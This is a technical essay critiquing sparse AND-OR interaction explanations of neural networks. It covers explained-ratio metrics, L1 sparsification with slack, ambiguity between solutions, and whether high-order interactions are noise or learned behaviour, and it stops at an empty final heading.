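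The table applies the measures to two invented functions: the sine example and the function with ten effects of 1 and a joint effect of −10. The explanation of each function keeps only the ten single-part terms.

| Measure | Sine example | Joint effect of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the full input | 0.841 | 0 |
| Output according to the explanation | 0.998 | 10 |
| Largest error | 0.157 | 10 |
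| Root mean squared error | 0.034 | 0.31 |
| R², outputs not centred | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| R², mean subtracted | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| R_Ω | 86.4% | 50% |

The joint-effect explanation scores slightly higher than the sine explanation on either version of R², but it is completely wrong on the full input, where the sine explanation is off by 19%. R_Ω ranks them sensibly here because each retained effect is positive and the largest error falls on the full input. It fails when the retained effects cancel or the errors fall on other inputs. The earlier explanation that dropped effects of 0.3 and −0.3 would score 100% because its errors cancel on the full input.

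To measure how many terms were enough, *Learning to Understand* kept the lowest-order interactions and refitted their values to minimise the squared error. Dropping the other terms without refitting can't give a higher R² for the same retained set, and will often give a lower one. The paper's finding that a few thousand terms bring R² close to 1 therefore applies to the refitted approximation, not to what remains when the other terms are only dropped.

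### What the explained ratio hides

Let A be the sum of |I(S)| over the retained set. Solving the definition of R_Ω for the error gives |e(N)| = A · (1/R_Ω − 1). A ratio of 97.6% therefore means the error is about 2.5% of the total size of the retained effects, not of the output.

The earlier example with retained effects of 10 and −9 had an R_Ω of 95% but missed half of the output. Heavier cancellation widens this gap. In another invented case, the positive retained effects add up to 30.25 and the negative ones to −29.75, so the explanation predicts 0.5. If the true output is 2, the explanation misses by 1.5, or three quarters of the output. But the absolute sum of the retained effects is 60, so R_Ω is 60/61.5 = 97.6%. If the output is a log-odds score, the network assigns the answer a probability of 88%, while the explanation implies 62%.

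Retaining more terms can raise R_Ω without improving the explanation. Adding effects of 20 and −20 to this case leaves the prediction at 0.5 and the error at 1.5, but R_Ω rises to 98.5%. For the same reason, a network with many large, opposing interactions tends to have a high R_Ω.

The three published values range from 95.80% to 99.12%. At 95.80%, the error is 4.4% of the absolute sum of the retained effects. If those effects hardly cancel, the error is also about 4% of the output. If 60% of that sum cancels, as in the legal models, the error is about 11% of what the explanation predicts. The 11% figure is only an illustration, because the legal models are much larger and the study of them also used OR terms. Since the ratio doesn't measure how much the effects cancel, a paper could report |e(N)| next to the output to make the relative error clear.

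Chen and colleagues plot a similar ratio called "matching precision". They measure the output as a change from v(∅) and find that a few salient interactions give a relatively high score. This ratio also includes the absolute sum of the effects, so cancellation can inflate it in the same way.

The near-zero squared error that Ren and colleagues report doesn't show how much error dropping interactions causes, because it is computed with all 2^n interactions. This also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. For a five-layer network trained on television news data, an explanation built from Shapley values has an error of 125.5, but it uses only ten scores, while the full set of interactions has 1,024 coefficients. A fair test of a sparse explanation would compute the error from the retained terms only. The paper defines that quantity as the objective for its deletion procedure, but its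 main curves for the trade-off between accuracy and length plot R_Ω instead.

### Salient terms tested on every mask

Chen and colleagues ran a more relevant test on BERT-base, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They selected sentences with 15 tokens and treated every token as a part, which gives 32,768 masked versions of each sentence. They predicted the model's output on each version using only v(∅) and the salient AND and OR interactions.

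They report that the salient interactions fit the outputs well on all the masked inputs. Universal matching does not guarantee this fit, so it is evidence about the network. In their main experiments, they set the threshold at 5% of the largest effect. If they used the same threshold here, the worst-case bound on the full input would be more than 3,000 times the largest effect. A close fit means the dropped terms were mostly tiny, largely cancelled each other out, or both.

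The paper plots the result with a shaded area for the errors, but the text does not state the largest or average error. The shaded area can show that the fit is good on most masked inputs, but it is a poor way to check the fit on the full sentence, which is one of 32,768 points, or on the 15 versions with a single token masked. Those are also the inputs on which the most AND interactions are active.

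Another plot in the same paper shows matching errors for BERT-base and BERT-large, but it uses all the interactions. Before extracting them, the researchers let each output shift by a small learned slack term, which they removed for the test. Universal matching then makes the error on each masked input equal to the size of its slack term, which the method keeps below a fixed limit. The method therefore guarantees the close fit in that plot, and only the SST-2 test on 15-token sentences measures the effect of dropping interactions.

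## How does L1 sparsification work when some error is allowed?

Deleting small interactions is the simplest way to shorten an explanation, but it often leaves more error than necessary. An optimiser can reduce this error by choosing which effects to keep and adjusting them to make up for the missing ones. Current AND-OR methods attempt both by minimising the L1 norm, the sum of the effects' absolute values.

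### The shortest explanation within a budget

Let w(S) be the effect that an explanation gives to the set S. It may differ from the exact interaction I(S). For an error budget b, the ideal problem is to

minimise the number of sets S with w(S) ≠ 0,

subject to |v(T) − Σ_{S ⊆ T} w(S)| ≤ b for every T ⊆ N.

The L0 norm of a list is the number of non-zero entries in it. Minimising it directly means searching through combinations of terms. An input with ten parts has 1,023 non-empty sets of parts. There are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten of those sets, and each choice needs its own fit.

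The usual approach is to keep the same constraints but minimise the L1 norm, Σ|w(S)|. This is a linear program, so standard solvers reliably find the minimum. Minimising a sum of squares would also be easy, but it produces few zeros. For example, if an explanation can put an effect of 2 on one set or split it equally between two, the sum of squares is 4 for the single term and 2 for the pair, so minimising squares favours the pair. The L1 norm is 2 in both cases. Because the problem is a linear program, at least one L1 minimum has no more non-zero effects than there are masked inputs with an error of exactly b. Other L1 minima may have more, and even the L1 minimum with the fewest non-zero effects can have more than the L0 solution.

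In their 2023 paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues set up the problem the other way round. They limit the number of terms and minimise the squared error summed over all masked inputs. Since this is just as hard, they replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

Σ_T (error on x_T)² + λ · Σ_S |w(S)|

A larger λ gives a shorter and less accurate explanation. Statisticians call this approach the lasso. It controls the total squared error, so the error on an individual masked input can still exceed a chosen limit.

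### Learning baselines, then deleting terms

Ren and colleagues first adjust the baseline values and keep every interaction, rather than minimising this expression over the effects themselves. Universal matching holds for any baseline, so the squared error stays at zero and only the L1 norm changes. They call this the safest way to reduce the loss.

An invented example is the function (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) at the input (2, 3). With both baseline values at 0, the interactions are 1 for the empty set, −2 for {1}, −3 for {2} and 6 for {1,2}. With both baseline values at 1, the only non-zero interaction is 2 for {1,2}. Both explanations are exact, but the L1 norm falls from 12 to 2.

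Changing the baseline changes the masked inputs and their outputs, so the shorter explanation describes the function under a different definition of absence rather than summarizing the longer one. This is a reason for Ren and colleagues to allow the baseline only a small range around each feature's average. In their television news experiment, the limit was 0.01 times the feature's variance. Unless the features are standardized, this limit depends on their units, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the permitted range a hundred times wider relative to the data.

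The second stage is the one-at-a-time deletion described earlier. Deleting the effect that adds the least error at each step does not always lead to the best final set. Suppose a function has effects of 1 on {1}, −1 on {1,2} and 0.6 on {3}, and we want to keep only one. The procedure first deletes {3}, which causes a mean squared error of 0.18, and then {1,2}, which raises the error to 0.28. Deleting {1} and {1,2} instead would have left an error of 0.25, because those two effects partly cancel.

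Refitting the remaining effects after each deletion would never increase the squared error. Ren and colleagues decided against it because they think that freely optimised effects lack a clear meaning. The Harsanyi interaction has a definition that does not depend on an optimiser, and it satisfies four axioms from game theory:

- Efficiency: the effects add up to the output on the full input.
- Linearity: adding two functions adds their effects.
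- Dummy: a part that has no influence has no effects.
- Symmetry: parts that play the same role have the same effects.

### The case for fitted effects

After deletion, the retained effects add up to v(N) − e(N). This breaks the efficiency axiom, which requires them to add up to v(N), unless the deleted effects cancel on the full input.

In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) argue for fitted effects. They choose a maximum order and use weighted least-squares regression to find the effects, for all interactions up to that order, that best predict the outputs on all the masked inputs. For single parts, one choice of weights gives the Shapley values, and another gives the Banzhaf values, a similar score from game theory. For higher orders, they prove that exactly one set of effects from such a regression satisfies the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms. In their view,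 an explanation limited to pairs should be the best one that pairs can give, so its effects should depend on the limit.

The three-part example from earlier shows the difference. Suppose that we allow only single parts and pairs. Deleting the order-3 term leaves an error of 0.2 on the full input. Faith-Shap matches the full input and the fully masked input exactly, and with three parts it weights the other six masked inputs equally. Working through the regression gives these effects:

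| Set | Exact interaction | Faith-Shap, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0.967 |
| {2} | 0 | −0.033 |
| {3} | 0 | −0.033 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 2.1 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.1 |
| {2,3} | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.2 | none |

The largest error falls from 0.2 to 0.033, but the fitted explanation has six terms, while deletion leaves three. The fitted explanation also gives {1,3} an effect of 0.1, although parts 1 and 3 do not interact when part 2 is masked.

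Fitted effects can satisfy the axioms that Ren and colleagues cite, which weakens their objection. However, the proof by Tsai and colleagues applies to a fixed list of terms, namely every set up to a given size. If an algorithm selects the terms based on the outputs, linearity can fail for both fitted effects and deletion, since the sum of two functions may lead to a different selection.

The stronger part of the objection is that fitting changes what a value means. The exact value of 2 for {1,2} comes from comparing four particular outputs of the network, while the fitted value of 2.1 also includes a share of the three-part effect. Fitted values are better for predicting outputs from a short list of terms, but a reader who wants to know how two parts interact on their own needs the exact value.

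### Splitting each output between AND and OR

The algorithm that Li and Zhang published in 2023 uses both types of interaction. Of the many exact explanations that this allows, the algorithm looks for the one with the smallest L1 norm:

1. Run the network on all 2^n masked inputs and record each output v(T).
2. Give every masked input an adjustable number p_T, and split its output into v_AND(T) = v(T)/2 + p_T and v_OR(T) = v(T)/2 − p_T.
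3. Apply the AND formula to v_AND and the OR formula to v_OR.
4. Adjust the numbers p_T to reduce Σ|I_AND(S)| + Σ|I_OR(S)|, and return to step 3.

All four steps preserve universal matching because the numbers p_T cancel when the two pieces are added. Chen and colleagues note that this is true even if the optimiser stops early.

In the three-part example, setting every p_T to 0 gives half of each AND interaction and half of each OR interaction, for a total of 11 terms with an L1 norm of 6. Setting p_T = −v(T)/2 gives only the seven OR interactions, with a norm of 8.7, and setting p_T = v(T)/2 gives only the four AND interactions, with a norm of 3.3.

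No split can go below 3.3. Every AND and OR effect is active on the full input, and only the constant is active when all the parts are masked. The effects other than the constant therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the sum of their absolute values is at least |v(N) − v(∅)|.

This bound also shows that L1 minimisation can resolve some ambiguities. Chen and colleagues' toy function has an exact description with four terms and an L1 norm of 4, and another with six terms and a norm of 6. The function rises from 0 to 4 as its parts switch on, so 4 is the lowest possible norm and the four-term description is an L1 minimum.

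But if every effect is positive, the L1 norm equals v(N) − v(∅) no matter how many terms there are. For example, suppose two parts each add 1 to the output. An explanation can assign an effect of 1 to each part, or an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 to the pair. The second explanation also fits, because one part alone activates only the OR effect, for an output of 1, while both parts together activate both effects, for an output of 2. Both explanations have two terms and a norm of 2, and any weighted average of them also has a norm of 2. Even the effect of a single part is ambiguous, because AND and OR interactions are the same when they involve only one part.

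The split also brings back the free optimisation that Ren and colleagues wanted to avoid. The AND effects are Harsanyi interactions, but of v_AND, a function that the optimiser constructs. Li and Zhang show that choosing the split is equivalent to choosing the AND and OR effects directly, subject to universal matching. The meaning of those effects therefore now depends on the optimiser.

### Adding slack

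Li and Zhang then allow a small error in order to shorten the explanation further. They add a slack term ε_T to each output and split the adjusted output in the same way:

v_AND(T) = (v(T) + ε_T)/2 + p_T

v_OR(T) = (v(T) + ε_T)/2 − p_T

Each slack term must stay within the budget, so |ε_T| ≤ b for every T. The algorithm usually starts with every p_T and ε_T at zero and adjusts them together. Li and Zhang suggest 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)| as the budget, while later papers use 2%. The later papers give a second reason for slack, which is that small irregularities in the outputs can produce large high-order interactions.

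After this step, universal matching is no longer guaranteed. The effects now reproduce v(T) + ε_T exactly, so the residual is −ε_T. Its size is at most b on every masked input, which is a stronger guarantee than a low average error. If the explanation uses only AND terms, this is exactly the L1 version of the ideal problem, because every list of effects within the budget corresponds to one choice of slack terms.

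The guarantee applies only while the explanation keeps all of its effects. In practice, researchers apply a salience threshold afterwards and keep only the larger ones. The residual then has two parts:

e(T) = −ε_T + (the sum of the dropped effects that are active on x_T)

The budget limits the first part but not the second.

Chen and colleagues report a close match for BERT-base and BERT-large after removing the slack terms. This match uses all the interactions, so it shows only that the errors stayed within the procedure's limit of 2% of |v(N) − v(∅)|. If |v(N) − v(∅)| were 6 on the log-odds scale, for example, no error could exceed 0.12.

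### The three-part example with a budget of 0.165

In the three-part example, v(N) − v(∅) = 3.3, so a 5% budget is 0.165. The table compares several explanations that use only AND terms and keep the constant at 0.

| Explanation | {1} | {1,2} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | L1 norm | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Delete {2,3} and {1,2,3} | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
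| Delete {2,3} only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Least-squares refit, two terms | 1 | 2.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 | 0.15 |
| L1 minimum, two terms | 1 | 2.135 | 0 | 0 | 3.135 | 0.165 |
| L1 minimum, three terms | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.135 | 3.135 | 0.165 |
| L1 minimum, four terms | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 3.135 | 0.165 |

Deleting the two smallest terms leaves an error of 0.3 on the full input, almost twice the budget. Staying within the budget takes three terms without refitting but only two with it, because raising the effect of {1,2} from 2 to 2.135 makes up for part of the deleted effects. The prediction is then 3.135 both when parts 1 and 2 are in place, where it is 0.135 too high, and on the full input, where it is 0.165 too low. No single-term explanation stays within the budget, so the L0 solution has two terms.

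The lowest possible L1 norm is 3.135, because the prediction for the full input must be at least 3.3 − 0.165 = 3.135 and the absolute values of the effects can't add up to less than their sum. The last three rows of the table all reach this minimum, although they have two, three and four terms. So do infinitely many other explanations, since moving any amount between 0 and 0.135 from {1,2,3} to {1,2} leaves the norm unchanged. An L1 solver may return any of them.

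The L1 minimum also has the maximum allowed error on the full input, usually the input the reader cares about most, because a smaller prediction there means a smaller norm. The least-squares refit has a slightly larger norm, but its largest error is only 0.15.

Some versions of the loss, including the one in Li and colleagues' 2026 pruning study, leave the constant out of the L1 norm. In this example, the optimiser could then raise the constant from 0 to 0.165 and reduce the other effects to a total of 2.97. The explanation would look smaller without using fewer terms, because part of the effect would have moved into the constant, which the norm excludes.

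Removing small effects after the optimisation can push the error over the budget. Suppose the solver returns another L1 minimum, with effects of 1 for {1}, 2.06 for {1,2} and 0.075 for {1,2,3}. A threshold of 5% of the largest effect is 0.103, which removes the order-3 term. The prediction for the full input then falls to 3.06, and the error rises to 0.24.

A solver can also find the range of each effect across all the L1 minima. In this example, the effect of {1} ranges from 0.835 to 1.165, that of {1,2} from 1.505 to 2.3, and that of {1,2,3} from 0 to 0.3. The outputs and the budget therefore support the first two effects but don't settle whether the third exists. Reporting these ranges would give a reader much more information than reporting a single solution.

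### Different starts, different explanations

This ambiguity appears to matter in real networks. Chen and colleagues ran the L1 optimisation twice on the same sentences, with different random starting values for the split, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type from the two runs.

| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
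| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

The paper summarises this as an overlap of only 21%, which is the highest of the four figures. Two random selections of 100 sets from the 1,024 possible for a ten-part input would overlap by 9.8% on average, and the overlap would be larger for inputs with fewer parts. The AND interactions of BERT-base therefore agree little better than chance. A list of 100 probably includes many weak effects, which may explain some of the disagreement. But in one sentence that the researchers plotted for BERT-large, even the five strongest interactions depended on the starting point.

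The loss is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in p, so it is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. The two results therefore can't quite be what Chen and colleagues describe, separate local minima with similar losses. Either many splits share the lowest loss, as in the examples above, or the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. The second possibility is plausible because Chen and colleagues drew the starting values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while Li and Zhang normally start at zero. A high-order interaction is then a signed sum of up to 1,024 random numbers, and the optimiser has to remove all of this noise. Solving the linear program exactly would show which explanation is correct.

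Starting at zero gives the same answer every time, but it only hides the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues instead extract interactions from several networks at once. For each set, their loss counts only the largest absolute effect across the networks, so a second network's effect on the same set adds nothing to the loss unless it is larger. This would allow many redundant effects, so they also add the ordinary L1 norm with a weight α between 0 and 1. For one input sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions with this method and 16 with the ordinary one.

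Raising α made the networks share fewer interactions but hardly changed how sparse the explanations were. This suggests that many explanations are about equally sparse, and that the loss determines which of them a researcher sees.

Li and colleagues still used the AND-OR extraction with slack in 2026 and acknowledged that the results are sensitive to the split. They used a similar joint loss to compare a network with its pruned version. The loss is 3 if both networks have an effect of 1 on the same set, and 4 if each has an effect of 1 on a different set. Because the loss is lower for shared interactions, more interactions may appear to survive pruning than would with separate extractions. The same caution applies to the 25 shared interactions in the BERT comparison, since the method was designed to increase that number.

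### Why compressed-sensing guarantees do not carry over

L1 minimisation works well in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Theorems in that field guarantee that it finds the true coefficients if few of them are nonzero and the measurements meet certain conditions. AND interactions do not meet one standard condition, that the basis vectors are nearly uncorrelated.

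The basis vector of a set S has one entry for each masked input, which is 1 if S is active there and 0 otherwise. With three parts, the vector of {1,2} has two ones, for the masked input {1,2} and the full input {1,2,3}. The vector of {1,2,3} has a single one, for the full input. These vectors overlap, with a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, compared with 0 for orthogonal vectors. Because of this overlap, moving 0.135 from one effect to the other changes the prediction on only one of the eight masked inputs.

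*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overlap for random masks. If each part stays in place with probability q, two nested sets that differ by one part have an expected overlap of √q. A typical guarantee requires an overlap below about 0.41, so q can be at most 0.17.

Such a low q also makes it hard to distinguish a set of d parts from the same set with one part removed. This requires a masked input that keeps the smaller set and masks the extra part, which a random mask does with probability q^(d−1) · (1 − q). At the highest permitted q, that is about 1 in 41 for d = 3, 1 in 1,400 for d = 5 and 1 in 9 million for d = 10. Raising q makes these inputs more common but increases the overlap again. Erginbas and colleagues therefore develop algorithms that choose each mask based on earlier outputs instead of at random.

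Switching to a different basis, such as parity functions, doesn't solve the problem. The parity functions of different sets have orthogonal vectors, but a function that is sparse in AND terms can be dense in parities. A single AND interaction of d parts needs 2^d non-zero parity coefficients, or 1,024 for ten parts.

Erginbas and colleagues show that a standard guarantee is unavailable, but L1 minimisation may still work on some networks. Their argument also concerns random samples of masks, while the AND-OR algorithm normally tests all 2^n masks. If the algorithm tests every mask and uses only AND terms and no slack, the outputs determine the effects uniquely. Overlap then causes no ambiguity, and minimising the L1 norm cannot change the effects.

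Allowing slack or adding OR terms again gives the L1 solver a choice between explanations. The OR vector of a single part is identical to its AND vector, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. These duplicates are easy to merge, but other ties remain. For any two parts, the AND and OR vectors of the pair add up to the sum of the two single-part vectors, so the solver can still exchange one pair of terms for the other without changing any prediction or the norm.

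## Are the dropped high-order interactions noise or learned behaviour?

Slack terms and salience thresholds mostly remove high-order interactions, which the papers usually call noise. In their sparsity proof, for example, Ren and colleagues call all interactions close to zero "noisy patterns", based only on their size. The word "noise" suggests randomness, but a trained network normally gives the same output for the same masked input. Experiments by the same research group also link high-order interactions to what networks learn late in training, including how they fit mislabelled samples. There are better reasons than randomness to leave many of these interactions out of a short explanation.

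### How errors grow with the order

Suppose that each measured output is v(T) + η_T, where the errors η_T are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The formula for an AND interaction of order k adds or subtracts the outputs for all 2^k subsets of S, so the error in I(S) is

Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · η_T

Changing the sign of an error doesn't change its variance, and the variances of independent errors add. The variance of the interaction is therefore 2^k σ², and its standard deviation is 2^(k/2) σ. Chen and colleagues prove this, and the result is the same for OR interactions, which also combine 2^k outputs.

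The errors need not be random. If we know only that each error is at most b in size, the interaction could shift by as much as 2^k b, which happens when every error has size b and pushes the sum in the same direction.

| Order | Outputs in the formula | Standard deviation with independent errors | Largest shift with errors up to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4σ | 2b |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8σ | 8b |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7σ | 32b |
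| 10 | 1,024 | 32σ | 1,024b |

If b is 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the difference between the full and the fully masked output, an order-5 interaction can shift by 1.6 times that difference. At order 10, even a limit of 2% allows a shift of about 20 times the difference.

Errors of this kind can make a sparse network look dense. In a hypothetical case with ten input parts, the output rises by 6 between the fully masked and the full input, and each output has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.06, or 1% of the rise. With a salience threshold of 0.15, the errors alone would push about 640 of the 1,023 interactions over the threshold, even if the network had no real interactions.

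This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the errors on two masked inputs have a correlation of r^d, where d is the number of parts in which the inputs differ. The variance of an order-k interaction is then

(2(1 − r))^k · σ²

Setting r = 0 gives the earlier result. With r = 0.5, the variance is σ² at every order. With r = 0.9, the standard deviation at order 5 is 0.018σ. So if masking one more part barely changes the error, high-order interactions are more stable than low-order ones.

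Measurements are needed to determine which case is closer to real networks. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, assume independent noise and cite earlier experiments in which the variance grew exponentially with the order. Those experiments support amplification, but a later study of perturbed networks, discussed below, suggests the amplification is weaker.

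### The case for leaving them out

If errors do grow with the order, a high-order interaction must be very large for its value to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues argue that adding different small noises to an input may produce completely different high-order interactions, which would make them a poor basis for an explanation. A reader also gains little from hundreds of interactions that almost cancel each other.

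Chen and colleagues' other reason is that networks trained for the same task often don't share these interactions. They call an interaction generalisable if it is salient in every network they compare, and they measure the fraction of a network's salient interactions that are generalisable.

Some of the agreement comes from their extraction method itself. It uses the joint loss described earlier, which favours shared interactions, and it ties the networks' AND-OR splits together. Each adjustable number p_T is the sum of a part common to all the networks and a part specific to one network. The specific part can be at most half the average size of v(N) − v(∅).

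The experiments used three pairs of networks:

- BERT-base and BERT-large, for sentiment classification
- LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, for predicting the next word
- ResNet-20 and VGG-16, for recognising the digit "3"

In all three, the networks were more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones. The interactions in LLaMA and Aquila-7B were also much more similar to each other than those in the two BERT models were. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to get rid of incorrect interactions, which would explain some of the disagreement between the BERT models.

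The strongest interactions do seem to be more than noise. Even without the joint loss, the two BERT models shared 16 of their top 50 interactions in the sentence mentioned earlier. Two random selections of 50 from the roughly 2,000 candidates would share about one. This result comes from a single sentence, but the overlap is too large to be chance.

The comparison between orders is harder to interpret, because there are more possible interactions at medium orders. Ten parts form 45 pairs but 252 sets of five. If ten pairs were chosen at random for each of two networks, the networks would share 2.2 pairs on average, compared with 0.4 if ten sets of five were chosen. Less sharing is therefore expected at medium orders even if they are no noisier, and a fair comparison would subtract the overlap expected by chance.

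Amplification can also make two networks appear to use different high-order patterns when they behave almost alike on every masked input. If their outputs differ by small, independent amounts, the differences between their interactions grow with the order, by the same algebra as before. Failing to find a shared interaction is therefore weak evidence that it was random in either network.

### A fixed network has fixed outputs

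The noise in the derivation has no obvious source in an ordinary experiment. The researcher fixes the parameters, the input and the baseline values, then runs the network on each masked input. Unless the network includes a random step, a second run gives the same outputs and therefore the same interactions. The slack term adjusts these repeatable outputs, so it can absorb small real effects as well as errors.

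Rounding is a partial exception. The bfloat16 number format, common in language models, can represent values between 4 and 8 only in steps of about 0.03. Rounding to the nearest step gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.009. If these errors are independent across masks, the formula increases the standard deviation to about 0.29 at order 10. A repeated run may reproduce the same rounding errors, so running the network in higher precision is a better test.

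Chen and colleagues introduce slack to remove small signals that they say AND-OR interactions cannot model. Taken literally, this contradicts universal matching, under which AND-OR interactions can reproduce even random outputs. But they need many terms to do so, and a signal may therefore end up in the slack because it is complicated, whether it is noise or learned behaviour.

Slack is still safer than it first appears, because it limits how much the outputs can change. For example, a hypothetical network might add 0.1 to its output when an even number of five particular parts is present and subtract 0.1 when the number is odd. The order-5 interaction has a size of 3.2, but a slack budget of 0.1 can remove the whole pattern. Removing it may delete something the network has learned, but it never changes an output by more than 0.1.

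Now suppose that the output is 1 when all five parts are in place and 0 otherwise. With the same error budget, the explanation must predict at least 0.9 for all five parts and at most 0.1 for any four. It may use slightly different terms to describe the effect, but its prediction must still rise by at least 0.8 when the fifth part is added.

Filtering out high-order or unshared interactions provides no such protection. If a researcher keeps only interactions of order 4 or lower, without refitting them, the explanation loses the whole effect of 1. The same happens if the researcher keeps only interactions shared with a second network that lacks this one. Calling an interaction noise is therefore riskier when it justifies one of these filters than when it justifies a small slack budget.

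### What networks learn late in training

The research group has also studied how interactions change during training. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers, two small BERT models and a 3D point cloud network for 512 epochs (passes through the training data). They sampled ten parts per input and added up the strength of the salient interactions at each order.

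Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. In the first phase of training, the networks lost most of their medium- and high-order interactions and gained low-order ones. In the second phase, they gradually learned interactions of increasingly high order. The second phase began around when the gap between test and training loss started to grow, a standard sign of overfitting.

The match in timing is only partly independent evidence, because the researchers used the growing loss gap to mark the boundary between the phases. They also found that most networks had only the lowest-order interactions just before this point, which the choice of boundary doesn't guarantee. But they report that test accuracy kept rising in the second phase. The networks were therefore learning useful patterns alongside overfitted ones, so we can't tell which kind an interaction is from when it appears.

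A second experiment compared interactions in training and test samples. For each order, the researchers averaged every interaction over the samples of a class, then computed the Jaccard similarity between the training and test averages. This measure counts positive and negative effects separately and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so identical averages score 1. In four image classifiers, the similarity fell steadily as the order rose.

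Some of this fall could be sampling error. High-order interactions may vary a lot between samples, which would make their averages over a limited number of samples less reliable. If both sets of averages were only independent normal noise with equal variance, their similarity would be about 0.17. Comparing two random halves of the training set would show how much similarity is lost to sampling error alone.

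The most direct evidence of learned behaviour comes from mislabelled training samples. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 0.17% of the training samples, which is about 100 of the 60,000 images for the digit dataset MNIST. The networks used interactions of much higher order for these samples than for correctly labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that high-order interactions generalise poorly.

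That conclusion is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to call the interactions noise. A network that assigns the wrong label to a picture because it saw that label in training has learned something about that picture. An explanation without the high-order interactions might describe what the network should have learned but leave out why it gives the wrong label.

### The theory of the two phases

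Ren, Zhang and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a regression in which noise gradually disappears. The target, w*, is the list of interactions in the finished network. Noise in the parameters makes each interaction's activation uncertain, with a variance of 2^k σ² at order k. The best estimate under that noise is

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2^n · diag(c))⁻¹ · JᵀJ · w*

The matrix J has a 1 where a masked input activates an interaction and a 0 elsewhere, and c lists the variances. The term with c is a penalty that shrinks the effects, and this penalty grows with the order of the interaction.

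The regression is easier to follow for one interaction on its own. Random masking leaves all k of its parts in place with probability 1/2^k, and the noise has variance 2^k σ². Minimising the expected squared error multiplies the effect by

1 / (1 + 4^k σ²)

An interaction of order k therefore reaches half its final size when σ² falls to 4^(−k), which is 1/4 for a single part, 1/64 for order 3 and 1/1,024 for order 5. As the noise shrinks during training, higher orders appear one after another. The full regression is more complicated because the interactions overlap, but Ren and colleagues prove that it also favours low orders, though less strongly as σ² falls.

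Their theoretical curves closely match the distributions measured in real networks. However, they chose σ² separately for each stage of training to get the best match, and they took w* from the final network, so the match tests the shape of the change but is not an independent prediction of what the network will learn.

In this theory, the noise comes from the training process, and the high-order interactions are part of the target, w*. When σ² reaches 0, the network has exactly the interactions in w*, including the high-order ones. Ren and colleagues warn that w* probably contains overfitted patterns and is not the ideal solution to the task, but the network can still compute those patterns.

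### Offsetting interactions on a few samples

The overfitted interactions are concentrated in certain samples. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that complex interactions with opposing effects appeared late in training and only on some samples, which they call confusing samples. On other samples, the networks continued to use mostly simple interactions.

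For VGG-11 on small photographs and ResNet-20 on handwritten digits, the samples with the highest training loss tended to have many high-order interactions that offset each other, while randomly chosen easier samples usually had only low-order interactions. However, some high-loss samples had few interactions of any kind, and some confusing samples did not have a high loss.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random parameters of a network's lower layers largely determine which samples become confusing. Two networks with different lower layers usually have completely different sets of confusing samples, even when they share an architecture and training data and have similar accuracy. If this is right, an interaction found in only one network may come from that network's random starting parameters and still be a stable part of how the trained network works.

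It also means average results can be misleading. A sparse explanation might fit well on almost every sample but miss most of the network's behaviour on the confusing ones. Anyone testing whether high-order interactions matter should look at these samples separately.

### Similar shapes from noise and overfitting

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to separate a network's generalisable interactions from its non-generalisable ones in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. They propose that generalisable interactions weaken as the order rises, while non-generalisable ones follow a spindle-shaped distribution and are strongest at medium orders.

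In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the parameters of trained image classifiers and measured the change in each interaction. In another, they used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input calculated from the network's gradients. Both produced spindles, which grew with the strength of the disturbance. The new interactions that networks learned in the overfitting phase also produced spindles.

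Random changes to the parameters and continued training on real data produce much the same spindle shape, so the shape is a poor test of whether the interactions are noise or learned behaviour.

The spindle also arises mostly because there are more possible interactions at medium orders. With ten parts, there are 10 interactions of order 1, 252 of order 5 and 10 of order 9. If the average interaction changed by the same amount at every order, the total change would be about 25 times as large at order 5 as at order 1. So we can't conclude from the spindle that an individual medium-order interaction is less stable than a low-order one.

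Independent errors in the outputs would make the total strength at order k proportional to C(n, k) · 2^(k/2), which peaks at order 6 for ten parts. Cheng and colleagues instead fit a spindle curve proportional to C(αn, k), where the scaling factor α allows for parts that don't interact. If α is at most 1, this curve peaks at order 5 or below. They report a good match to the measured changes, which suggests that real disturbances are amplified less than independent output errors would be.

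Cheng and colleagues can fit the two shapes to a network and estimate how much strength belongs to each. When they added more noise, the estimated spindle grew and the decaying part changed little. But they acknowledge that the method can't classify individual interactions. Some interactions in the decaying part don't generalise and some in the spindle may, so the method is little help in deciding whether to drop a particular one.

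### Checks that could separate the explanations

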